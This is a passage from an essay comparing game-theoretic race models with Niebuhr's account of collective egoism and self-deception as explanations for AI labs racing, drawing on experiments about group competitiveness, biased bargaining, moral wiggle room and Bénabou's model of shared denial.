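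It is less clear that the rhetoric has led China to race. Rendall and colleagues, who still doubted in October 2026 that China was racing, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were racing, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Eight years after the 2018 warning, the rhetoric seems to have affected American arguments about regulation more than Chinese conduct. China's leaders may have ignored it, may be racing in secret, or may respond later.

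None of this work measures enmity directly. Researchers could ask the same officials and engineers every year how bad it would be if a particular rival succeeded, and compare the answers with what the rival had done since the last survey. If enmity rose after the rival became less careful and fell after it became more careful, that would fit a calculating player who learns from experience. If enmity rose while the rival's conduct stayed the same, and rose most among people whose own organization was gaining from the race, Niebuhr's explanation would look much stronger.

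## Experiments on whether groups compete harder than individuals

In a laboratory, researchers can offer individuals and groups the same choice for the same reward, a controlled comparison that isn't possible in real events like the missile gap. Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues began doing this in the 1980s, using the prisoner's dilemma, and nearly always found that groups competed more than individuals.

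### Three students against three

In the usual comparison, one student plays against another, or a group of three plays against another group of three, and each side chooses to cooperate or compete. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) includes a version in which two sides that cooperate get 60 points each, and two sides that compete get 40 each. If only one competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Competing therefore earns a side 20 more points, whatever the other side does, and leaves the other side with 40 fewer.

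As before, *w* is the weight a player gives to the other side's result. In this game, cooperating is the better choice when *w* exceeds one half. A group that competes where its members would have cooperated alone acts as if *w* had fallen, which is how collective egoism would appear in the payoff table. The psychologist John Thibaut named the finding the discontinuity effect because hostility between groups contrasts sharply with the friendliness of the people in them. The same contrast had puzzled Niebuhr in Detroit.

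In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was wider when group members decided jointly rather than separately, when the participants could communicate freely, and when their interests clashed severely. The gap was narrower when experimenters made the opponent reciprocate than when they made it cooperate or let it choose freely.

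Competing against an opponent that reciprocates leaves a group worse off over several rounds, and groups apparently take this into account. This fits game-theoretic models, since it suggests that the right incentives can restrain even a selfish group. AI companies make joint decisions and have severe conflicts of interest, which should widen the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals, but they also watch and respond to each other's moves, which should narrow it.

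Communication widens the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals, mainly because of its effect on individuals. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reports that individuals compete far less when they can talk to each other, while groups distrust what the other group tells them and benefit less from talking. A meeting between two AI labs might therefore achieve less than the friendliness of the participants would suggest.

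Researchers have found the effect among Dutch and Japanese participants, in diaries of everyday life and in an experiment where groups traded folded paper figures. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports it in a negotiation over several issues. The Japanese result matters because general trust is thought to be lower in Japan than in Western societies, so the gap between groups and individuals might have been smaller there. Still, some of the psychologists who did the most to establish the effect also wrote the meta-analysis, and most of the experiments were run before psychologists commonly registered their predictions in advance.

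The 2025 experiment has the same weakness because Wildschut and Insko completed it before that practice became common. They told some of their 398 students that they would each deal with another student, and told the others that they belonged to a group of about ten that would deal with another group. They said a majority vote would settle each group's choice, but nobody counted the votes, the members never spoke to each other, and each student made a single choice alone. The students who thought they were in groups still competed more than those who thought they were acting individually.

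### Greed, fear and loyalty

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the gap. One is fear, since people expect groups to be less trustworthy than individuals. The others are forms of greed. Members can encourage each other to be selfish, and a joint decision makes each of them harder to blame than an individual who betrays someone alone. Group members may also feel obliged to put their own side first, or tell themselves that they are competing for their teammates' sake.

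The last two reasons resemble Niebuhr's argument that patriotism turns the unselfishness of citizens into the selfishness of nations. Psychologists in this field have noticed the resemblance and quoted his 1941 comparison of individual and group morality. His argument does not depend on anonymity within a group, since patriots are often glad to be identified.

In a prisoner's dilemma, fear of betrayal should make no difference to a calculating player, who gains by competing whatever the other player does. It matters to people who would like to cooperate, but only with somebody who will do the same. For them the game is really an assurance game, and they compete if they expect betrayal.

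Garza, Becker and Kugler compared three games to separate fear from greed. In the stag hunt, an assurance game, only fear gives a player a reason to compete. In the game of chicken, where the worst result comes from both sides competing, only greed does. Kugler and colleagues report that groups competed more than individuals in both games, by similar amounts, and that the gap was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. Fear and greed therefore both seem to be real motives, and to be stronger in groups than in individuals.

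Other experiments vary the size of each side. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments in which competition was highest with three against three, lower with three against one, and lowest with one against one. This suggests that people compete more both because they belong to a group and because they face one. But Kugler and colleagues mention two other experiments in which players did not seem to care whether their opponent was a group.

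If groups do compete more, it is reasonable to fear them more. A lab that expects the worst from a rival company, but not from the engineers who work there, may be right. Greed is therefore better evidence for Niebuhr than fear. The cleanest test of greed is the dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so the side dividing it has nothing to fear. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, report that groups of three gave away almost 40 per cent less than individuals. Groups of two gave about as much as individuals, and when the two members disagreed, the more generous one had more influence.

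In other experiments the selfish members had more influence. Kugler and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a single member who wanted to defect got the whole group to defect more than half the time. It is unclear why the experiments differ, but the difference matters for any lab that hopes a few conscientious people will restrain it.

A leader who decides alone is still under pressure from the group. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who were accountable to their group competed harder than individuals who played for themselves. The experiment on accountability and parochialism also links accountability to one's own side with a wider gap between how hard groups and individuals compete. This appears to be the opposite of the effect of accountability to an opponent, which makes people behave better. A chief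 executive who answers to a board, investors and staff is in the same position as the accountable leaders.

Responsibility for others can also make people less willing to cooperate. Charness and Jackson had people play a stag hunt either for themselves or on behalf of a pair. About a third of them changed their behavior when they were responsible for a partner, and almost 90 per cent of those chose the less risky strategy. In a stag hunt, that means refusing to cooperate, which does not depend on trusting the other side. These people gave up the best result for everyone, apparently to protect their partners, which makes them the nearest thing in the experiments to Niebuhr's patriot.

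In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, players with more power competed more than players with equal power, whether they were individuals or groups. This is hard to explain by payoffs. In one unequal version of the game, the stronger side could change the weaker side's result by 40 points, while the weaker side could change the stronger side's by only 20. Competing still gained each side 20 points. The stronger side's choice therefore had the same effect on both sides' results as in the equal game, so a player with a fixed *w* would choose the same in both.

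Niebuhr would have expected this, since he thought that power increases the desire for power. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because in an earlier experiment that Wildschut and Insko cite, stronger players trusted their opponents more but still tended to compete more. However, this result combines this version of the game with another in which the stronger side had more to gain by competing, so it is weaker evidence about this version alone.

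### Cleverer as well as more selfish

Economists have also compared groups with individuals, but they asked whose choices are closer to those of a perfectly rational and selfish player. Individuals in laboratory games often depart from this standard by cooperating, sharing and making mistakes. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concluded that groups are more likely to make the choices that standard game theory predicts, while biases, mental limits and concern for others affect individuals more. Kugler and colleagues reviewed about 25 years of research and reached a similar conclusion.

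One example is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others work that out, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Kugler and colleagues report that groups started no lower than individuals, but their guesses fell faster over the next three rounds, as groups learned more quickly what the other players would do.

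Groups are also less prone to some common errors. In one experiment that Kugler and colleagues review, discussing a question reduced overconfidence by 24 per cent. In a well-known puzzle, people judge whether a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of individuals in early research chose it. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) reports that fewer people make this mistake in groups of two or three.

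These skills do not always make a group richer. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player has $10 and sends it all, there is $30 to share. A selfish second player will return nothing, so a first player who expects this will send nothing, and the two will miss out on the extra $20. According to Conversable Economist, groups send less and return less than individuals. They correctly see that trusting is risky, but they end up with less money to share.

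Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans, whose work Kugler and colleagues describe, let players harvest a resource that could run out. Groups that had the resource to themselves were more far-sighted than individuals. When several players could take from the same resource, groups again competed harder than individuals did. The groups had not become less intelligent, and apparently used their intelligence to get more for themselves.

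Niebuhr held in 1932 that groups are less able than individuals to use reason to guide and check their impulses. The groups in these experiments reasoned at least as well as individuals in most tasks and were still more selfish. This is consistent with his conclusion that groups are more selfish, but weak reasoning does not seem to be the cause.

A defender of Niebuhr could answer that he expected reason to show people that others' interests count as much as their own, but knew that people also use their intelligence to get what they want. On this view, the groups used reason to guide their impulses but not to restrain them. That is a fair reading, but Niebuhr also said that emotion overwhelms thought in groups, and a group that carefully works out its best move is not acting on emotion.

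The groups in these experiments were also much smaller than nations. Three students in a room can reconsider a decision together, which Niebuhr thought millions of citizens could not do, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether nations reason badly. The few people who run an AI lab are more like the three students, so they may calculate well and still care too little about everyone else. Niebuhr's 1941 explanation, pride rather than weak reason, fits such people better.

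Another possible explanation is that some individuals cooperate because they do not understand the game. If groups compete harder only because they notice that competing earns more, the gap between groups and individuals is not evidence of a moral difference. This may explain some results in complicated games, but not those of the 2025 experiment. Every student in it took a quiz on the rules, had any mistakes corrected and then decided alone, so nobody in a supposed group could have learned from the other members.

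### Where groups do no worse

The pattern has many exceptions. In one market experiment, groups that moved first produced less than individuals did, which left more of the market for the other side. In a game where one player bids for another's labor, groups that talked face to face worked harder for their employers than individuals did, though groups that communicated by computer did not. Kugler and colleagues also mention an experiment in which groups and individuals behaved alike when one side could tax the other and the other could destroy its own income in protest.

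Contests are especially relevant to AI races because people often spend more on winning than the prize is worth to them. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If both spend 40, each expects only 10. Sheremeta and Zhang found that groups overspent less than individuals in contests of this type. In some auctions, however, groups overpaid more often than individuals did, so a group that calculates well can still get carried away by the excitement of competing.

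Groups may also be better than individuals at reaching a good equilibrium when one exists. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter studied six games in which players do well if they all coordinate, and found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals. This conflicts with the result of Garza and colleagues' stag hunt, where groups competed more. If an AI race is an assurance game, it matters a great deal which result applies, and the experiments do not settle that.

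Whyte gave people a failing project that had already used up a lot of money and asked whether they would invest more. Groups made the mistake of continuing more often than individuals did. This tendency could keep a race going after its purpose has disappeared. It fits the worry in Washington in 1945 about abandoning the atomic bomb project, and it is closer to what Niebuhr meant by a lack of self-criticism than anything in the guessing game.

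The economists' findings mostly support the race models. These models treat each lab as a single self-interested player that calculates well, an assumption that fits most individuals poorly but fits groups better. The more often experiments confirm Niebuhr's claim about group selfishness, the more reasonable it is to model an AI lab as a calculating egoist.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, uses a game that, unlike these games, models a technology race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

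The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who had made Unsafe choices and won or tied the race risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in it. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A player who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

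Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round on, players chose it 56 per cent of the time in both versions. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. They had also predicted that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe, but they found no such link.

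The rules may explain why the risk mattered so little. The next table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The figures follow from the rules and are not experimental results.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
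| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the rival is always Safe, one Unsafe move wins the whole prize. That move adds at least 40 points even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, because a player who is Unsafe in one round out of nine runs only a ninth of that risk. At the higher risks, two players who are always Unsafe do much worse than two who are always Safe, but either would do even worse by switching to always Safe while the other stayed Unsafe. People who understood this had a strong reason to be Unsafe at least once at every level of risk.

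After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. A player whose rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. In the regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

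The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. But after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

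Both accounts can explain the copying. A game theorist would see reciprocity, a common strategy in repeated games, and Niebuhr would see fear. But the participants were strangers with no colleagues to impress and no mission or company to be loyal to, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. People evidently can race without collective egoism, which supports the incentive account. Domingos and Han did not test groups, so their result is not evidence against Niebuhr's claim that groups would race harder.

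Taste for risk, as measured by the gambling test, did not predict who would race. This also slightly favors the situation over the racers' traits as an explanation, but only slightly, because Niebuhr blamed pride and anxiety, which nobody measured. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it later, which suggests that they brought some lasting difference with them. The pattern among players who fell behind fits the models in which weak teams take bigger risks. The leaders who kept choosing Unsafe look a little more like the people Niebuhr described, who never feel secure enough.

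The experiment found no effect of risk, a result that is harder for game theorists to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan about whether greater danger restrains rivals, but all three model a disaster as harming both sides. In this experiment, one player's setback took nothing from the other, so a reckless player endangered nobody else.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in August. Average rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent but, unlike people, hardly responded to its rival's previous move. Most of the models also used a much narrower range of strategies than people did. A small model tested separately recalled the rules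 almost perfectly but worked out the state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Its moves are therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a race it understood, and none of the models' results shows what drives people.

### The missing experiment

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals in simple dilemmas, and Domingos and Han have studied individuals in a race. To test Niebuhr against the incentive models, an experiment would need to compare groups with individuals in a race where a disaster would harm both sides.

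Individuals play against individuals, and groups of three against groups of three, with the same stakes per person. Each player starts with 60 points and chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, they split a prize of 100, and if only one is hasty, it takes the whole prize. Each hasty player adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys everything both players have. The expected results are then:

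| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 110, 110 | 48, 128 |
| **A is hasty** | 128, 48 | 66, 66 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which haste always gains a player 18 points and reduces the other's score by 62. Being careful is the better choice if *w* exceeds 0.29. In a second version, each player's haste endangers only that player's own points. Haste still gains 18 points against a careful rival but reduces the rival's score by only 50, so being careful is better only if *w* is at least 0.36. Sharing the disaster should therefore make some individuals more careful. If Niebuhr was right that groups give less weight to what happens to the other side, it should restrain groups less.

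Before learning the rival's choice, every player would say what it would do if the rival were careful and if the rival were hasty. A player who would be hasty even against a careful rival has nothing to fear, so greed is the likely reason. Players would also estimate how likely the rival was to be careful. If groups were hastier only because they expected their rivals to be hasty, better information about rivals might be enough to restrain them, but it would not be enough if they would also exploit a rival they knew to be careful.

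The results would most strongly support the incentive models if groups and individuals made the same choices, or if any difference disappeared once they had the same expectations. They would most strongly support Niebuhr's view if groups were hastier than individuals against a careful rival, and if groups that had worked together for a cause were hastier still. If groups were more careful than individuals, that would count against his view.

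The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 56 per cent of individuals and 70 per cent of groups were hasty, researchers would need about 185 individuals and 185 three-person groups in each of the two versions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That comes to 1,480 participants, about three times as many as Domingos and Han recruited.

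## Do racers deceive themselves or say what serves them?

People in a race often say that they have to lead because somebody worse would lead otherwise. The founders of the imaginary lab Tiller said it, and so have real governments. One speaker may have reached this view by weighing the evidence. Another may not believe it, but say it because it attracts money, recruits and friendly regulators. A third may believe it sincerely, but would have asked for better evidence if the conclusion had been less convenient. Niebuhr expected the third case to be common because he thought people deceive themselves before they deceive others. The race models require only that racers calculate honestly and lie to others when lying is to their advantage.

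The three readings concern how a speaker came to make the claim, which is a separate matter from whether it is true. A convenient belief can be correct and a careful judgment can be wrong. Three kinds of evidence would help to tell the readings apart:

| | Judgment from evidence | Strategic message | Belief shaped by interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private, the speaker | says the same | says something else | says the same |
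| Offered a bet on the claim, the speaker | accepts | declines | accepts |
| After moving to a rival, the speaker | keeps the old view | changes only the public claim | comes to favor the rival |

Private statements and bets can show whether people believe what they say, but not whether they have deceived themselves. Robert McNamara privately thought that fewer missiles than he requested would be enough, which shows that his request was partly a message to Congress. Daniel Ellsberg refused a pension, which shows that his alarm about nuclear war was real, but not whether working for an Air Force contractor had made him readier to believe in the missile gap.

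Private emails, shareholdings and job changes can all be misleading evidence of what people in a race believe. Executives who expect a court to read their emails may write them for the court. Employees who hold shares in a lab may expect it to make money without believing that it is safer than its rivals. A promise to slow down if independent inspectors found a rival to be just as careful would be better evidence of that belief. People who change employers may have changed their minds before they moved, so researchers have to assign roles at random to find out whether a role changes a belief.

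### Two readings of one lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students a lawsuit to settle. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. Both knew they had read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the ruling of a judge who had read the same pages would apply. Before bargaining, each student guessed that ruling, with a reward for coming close.

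The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded only $30,560. Both sides had identical information and gained nothing by misreporting what they thought. Their disagreement was also expensive, because 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, the guesses were about $6,600 apart in pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in pairs that did not.

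Half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses of their own case before making their guesses. In those pairs the gap was smaller, at $4,676, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had not helped. Those warned expected to see it in their opponent but thought themselves immune.

An earlier version of the experiment, from 1995, tested whether the role itself causes the bias. Some bargainers learned which side they were on before reading the case and others only afterwards, and those who knew beforehand settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They called the replication a success, although their own statistical analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect on settlement. The effect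 on beliefs replicated better, at about half its original size, which is still considerable. So there is good evidence that taking a side biases how people read a case, and weaker evidence that this bias prevents agreements.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that found the same bias in judgments of fairness. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of information. On their account, each side gives more weight to the information that favors it, without having to invent anything.

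### Debaters who come to believe their side

Competitive debating comes closer to the position of a company spokesman, because debaters have to persuade other people. The organizers assign each team a side at random, and everybody knows the assignment carries no information about who is right. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. They asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, using statements that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement gave the share of British people who thought the system did their country more harm than good. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

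Before the competition, debaters who would later argue for a motion held the same beliefs as those who would argue against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on whether teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win, which did not depend on their own talent. An hour of hearing the other side did not close either gap. The next day, after at least one unrelated debate, the gap on the facts was still 80 per cent of its size right after the original debate.

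Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The gap on the facts stayed the same, and the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which could have been chance. This counts against the strategic reading, since debaters who were just saying what suited their side should have stopped when the prize for honesty was ten times larger. The more experienced half of the debaters were about half as biased as the rest on the facts, but just as biased in their confidence. Experienced adjudicators predicted the bias fairly well, so the debating community knows about it, but its members are still biased.

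The seven-point gap between the sides is small. If both sides moved equally, a debater who would otherwise have put the chance at 50 per cent would put it at 53 or 54. Schwardmann and colleagues found effects only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, and a debater's side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate. A shift of this size would matter in a race only if the racers were already close to a tipping point. In the assurance game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, the tipping point is 50 per cent, so a lab would stop being careful if its estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful fell from 52 to 48 per cent.

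But the debaters had 15 minutes, and they knew they might be arguing the opposite case that afternoon. People at an AI lab may argue for its mission for years, among colleagues who do the same, and their salaries and friendships may depend on it. Nobody has measured how these conditions change the effect. They may strengthen it, or people may get used to their own side's arguments and discount them.

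The debating results also make it harder to tell strategy from self-deception. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. The evidence is thin, but the finding fits a theory that people deceive themselves partly because it makes them more convincing. If the theory is right, a founder who has to win over investors every month has a practical reason to believe the pitch, and so do the people who hire founders.

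Some evidence from finance passes the betting test. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the crash of 2008. They were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a home of their own at the peak of the bubble, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. Managers who knew the market was unsound and kept quiet to protect their bonuses would have rented. However, people were not randomly assigned to these jobs, and optimists may have chosen to work in mortgages. Any survey of AI labs would have the same problem.

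### Choosing not to know

People can also keep a good opinion of themselves by choosing not to learn how their actions affect others. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, starts with a choice that Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes. A player can take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Most players chose the fair split, but when they could leave the effect on the stranger uncertain, generosity fell. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed this with stricter controls, including a double-blind design. Players could ignore the consequences for the other person by clicking a button, at no cost, and they chose to remain ignorant.

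A simple incentive model does not easily explain this behavior. If *w* is the weight that a player gives to the stranger's money, the player should prefer the fair split whenever *w* exceeds one quarter, because the player gives up $1 and the stranger gains $4. A player with a higher *w* should want to know what is at stake, since the information is free and might change the decision. A player with a lower *w* would take the $6 even when informed. Neither would both choose the fair split when informed and avoid the information when it is optional. People who do both seem to care more about not having to see themselves as selfish than about the stranger. This is close to Niebuhr's view that hypocrisy is evidence of a conscience.

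In another version, two players chose together, and the stranger did badly only if both chose selfishly. Each player was much more likely to be selfish in this version. A lab engineer is in a similar position, because a disaster would require many people to let something pass, and each can assume that someone else will object.

A manager who never commissions a test that might delay a release need not hold any false belief, and can truthfully say that the company knows of no problem. Private emails would match public statements, and the manager might even accept a bet. The evidence would be the missing test, which is harder to find than a lie. To detect this habit, researchers should look at which questions a lab funds and whether it spends less on those with unwelcome answers.

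### How denial spreads

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical discussion of these experiments, notes that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of one's peers share them. Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, worked out when this happens. The people in his model choose what to believe, consciously or not, by weighing the comfort of hope against the harm from mistakes. The model doesn't assume that they are stupid or under social pressure.

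The following example uses invented numbers to follow his steps. Five colleagues share the results of a project equally and initially think the project is 80 per cent likely to be sound.

1. *News arrives.* All five see the same signal, and it is bad: the project is unsound.
2. *They respond to it.* Each can accept the news, or push it out of mind and go on believing in the project.
3. *They act.* Those who accept the news stop working. Those who deny it continue, at a personal cost of 1.
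4. *They wait.* While they wait for the result, they enjoy or dread what they expect, and this feeling is worth a quarter of the expected result.
5. *They find out.* If the project had been sound, each person working on it would have added 2 to everybody's result. Since it is unsound, each one takes away 2.

The totals for one colleague are then:

| | Other four accept the news | Other four deny it |
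|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the news** | 0 | −10 |
| **Denies it** | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Denial subtracts 3 in both columns, 1 for the wasted work and 2 for the damage it does to the person in denial, but the value of the comfort differs. If the others accept the news and stop, the truth is dull but painless, so denial replaces a feeling worth 0 with a hope worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 lost. If the others carry on, someone who faces the truth knows they are about to lose 8 and dreads it, a feeling worth −2. Denial replaces that dread with a hope worth 1.5, a gain of 3.5, which leaves the person 0.5 better off.

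The hope is weaker in the second case because people who always suppress bad news have some idea that they do. They cannot fully trust their own optimism, so their hope returns only to the 80 per cent they started with, but denial is still the better choice for them.

This is an assurance game over beliefs. Each colleague prefers to face the facts if the others face them and to ignore them if the others ignore them, so the group can settle into either habit. Each person's payoff is 0 if everyone is realistic and −9.5 if everyone is in denial. Bénabou calls the principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

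Denial does not always spread. Suppose the project were still worth finishing after the bad news, only less profitable. The others' blind enthusiasm would then help everyone, the truth would be easier to bear, and each person would have less reason to avoid it. Bénabou regards this as ordinary good morale. Denial is contagious only when other people's mistakes do harm. For both habits to be stable, that harm also has to be large enough:

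(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>)

Here *q* is the chance that the project is sound, *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> are what a sound and an unsound project are worth to each person if everybody works on it, and 1 − *α* is the share of a person's result that depends on the others. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20, or 4, and the right side is 0.8 × 10, or 8. Both habits can be stable there only if at least 40 per cent of the result depends on other people. With these numbers, both are stable if hope and dread count for between about 21 and 30 per cent of the expected result. Everyone faces facts below that range, and nobody does above it.

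Denial makes people less hopeful on average than realism does. Under realism, the five are delighted 80 per cent of the time and flat the rest, for an average feeling of 2. Under denial they always feel the same guarded hope, worth 1.5, because when they hear good news they suspect that somebody has suppressed the bad. They would therefore do well to agree in advance to protect anyone who brings bad news, because once it has arrived they may all prefer not to hear it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. Tiller's engineer would have needed a guarantee of protection before anyone knew what she would find.

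Workers in a hierarchy suffer badly if their manager loses touch with reality, while the manager suffers much less from one worker's delusions. Subordinates in the model therefore adopt their leader's realism or denial, but have little effect on the leader's.

### Denial in a race with a shared hazard

Bénabou wrote about banks, NASA and Enron, so applying his model to an AI race is an inference. He considered projects most prone to collective denial when they were new and complex, with good prospects, a small chance of disaster and participants who could not easily get out. An AI race fits this description well. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster caused by either firm ends both firms' profits. A lab that accepts a warning sign as real must therefore also accept that a rival that ignores it may ruin them both, and that stopping its own work would not remove that danger. The lab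 would find the warning easier to accept if the rival were acting on it.

The fit is imperfect because the five colleagues all gain when their project succeeds, whereas a lab loses business when its rival succeeds. In Bénabou's general version, denial can still spread between rivals, because it spreads wherever one party's mistake harms another in the bad case. But a lab that expects to share a safe future with a strong competitor has a less attractive future to imagine, so it gains less from denial than a colleague would.

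Much of the race also doesn't require labs to deny the danger. Rivals who see it clearly go about as far as a firm that keeps wrongly expecting its competitor to stand still, so up to that point self-deception would change what labs think but not what they do. Beyond that point, self-deception matters because each lab would stop if the other did. A lab that had convinced itself the danger wasn't real would not stop, and its rival would then have to live with the dread or deny the danger too.

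It is less obvious what the labs would be denying. Many of their leaders openly discuss the danger and sign statements about it, so they are not denying that AI is risky. They could more easily be denying evidence about themselves, such as signs that their safety methods do not work or that a rival is as careful as they are.

Experiments suggest that people discount bad news about themselves. In two studies that Bénabou reviews, researchers repeatedly gave people accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test, paid them for correct estimates of their rank, and compared their estimates with what the evidence justified. People adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and by closer to the right amount after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank at the end. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that a rank reflected nothing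 about the person.

If the extension to races is right, it yields two predictions that the race models do not. Staff opinion at a lab should follow the chief executive's more than the reverse. And when one lab publicly accepts a bad test result and pauses, people at rival labs should become more willing to believe similar results of their own. In an ordinary race model, the pause would change the rival labs' lead and perhaps their trust in the lab that paused, but not how they interpret their own tests.

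### What Niebuhr still adds

In Bénabou's model, people choose their beliefs much as they choose their effort, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Evidence of self-deception alone is therefore no longer a reason to prefer Niebuhr's account to the game theorists'. Bénabou also specifies when denial should spread and when it should die out, which Niebuhr never did. But Bénabou and Niebuhr still differ about why people deceive themselves and whether they are to blame.

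The colleagues in Bénabou's model deny a danger because it is unpleasant to think about, whoever caused it. Niebuhr's sinners want to be in the right, so they deny mainly their own part in a danger and may be quick to see it in others. In *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*, Bromwich quotes Niebuhr on well-meaning fanatics who cannot see that they are "not as good as they esteem themselves". A racer who is truly frightened of AI but makes an exception for one company fits this description better than Bénabou's model. So does the player who shares fairly when informed but prefers not to be. This contrast is an inference, but researchers could test it by asking whether people at a lab underestimate all the risks of AI or only those that their own lab creates.

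The model also has a counterpart to Niebuhr's claim that self-deception is never complete. Bénabou includes a measure of how aware people are of their own habit of suppressing bad news, from fully aware to not at all, and Niebuhr would have ruled out the lowest value. But in the model this awareness gives people only a general doubt, like that of someone who knows their watch tends to run slow, whereas Niebuhr meant an uneasy conscience about a particular act.

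That difference matters for blame. The equations show that shared denial leaves everyone worse off, but not whether a person who joins in has done wrong. The bargaining experiment gives Niebuhr some support. Students who listed the weaknesses of their own case lost most of their bias within minutes, so they were able to correct it, and the others had not tried. People can fairly be held responsible for an error they could have found by looking. But the students looked because a researcher told them to, and a lab under pressure may have nobody to do that.

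### A charge that anyone can make

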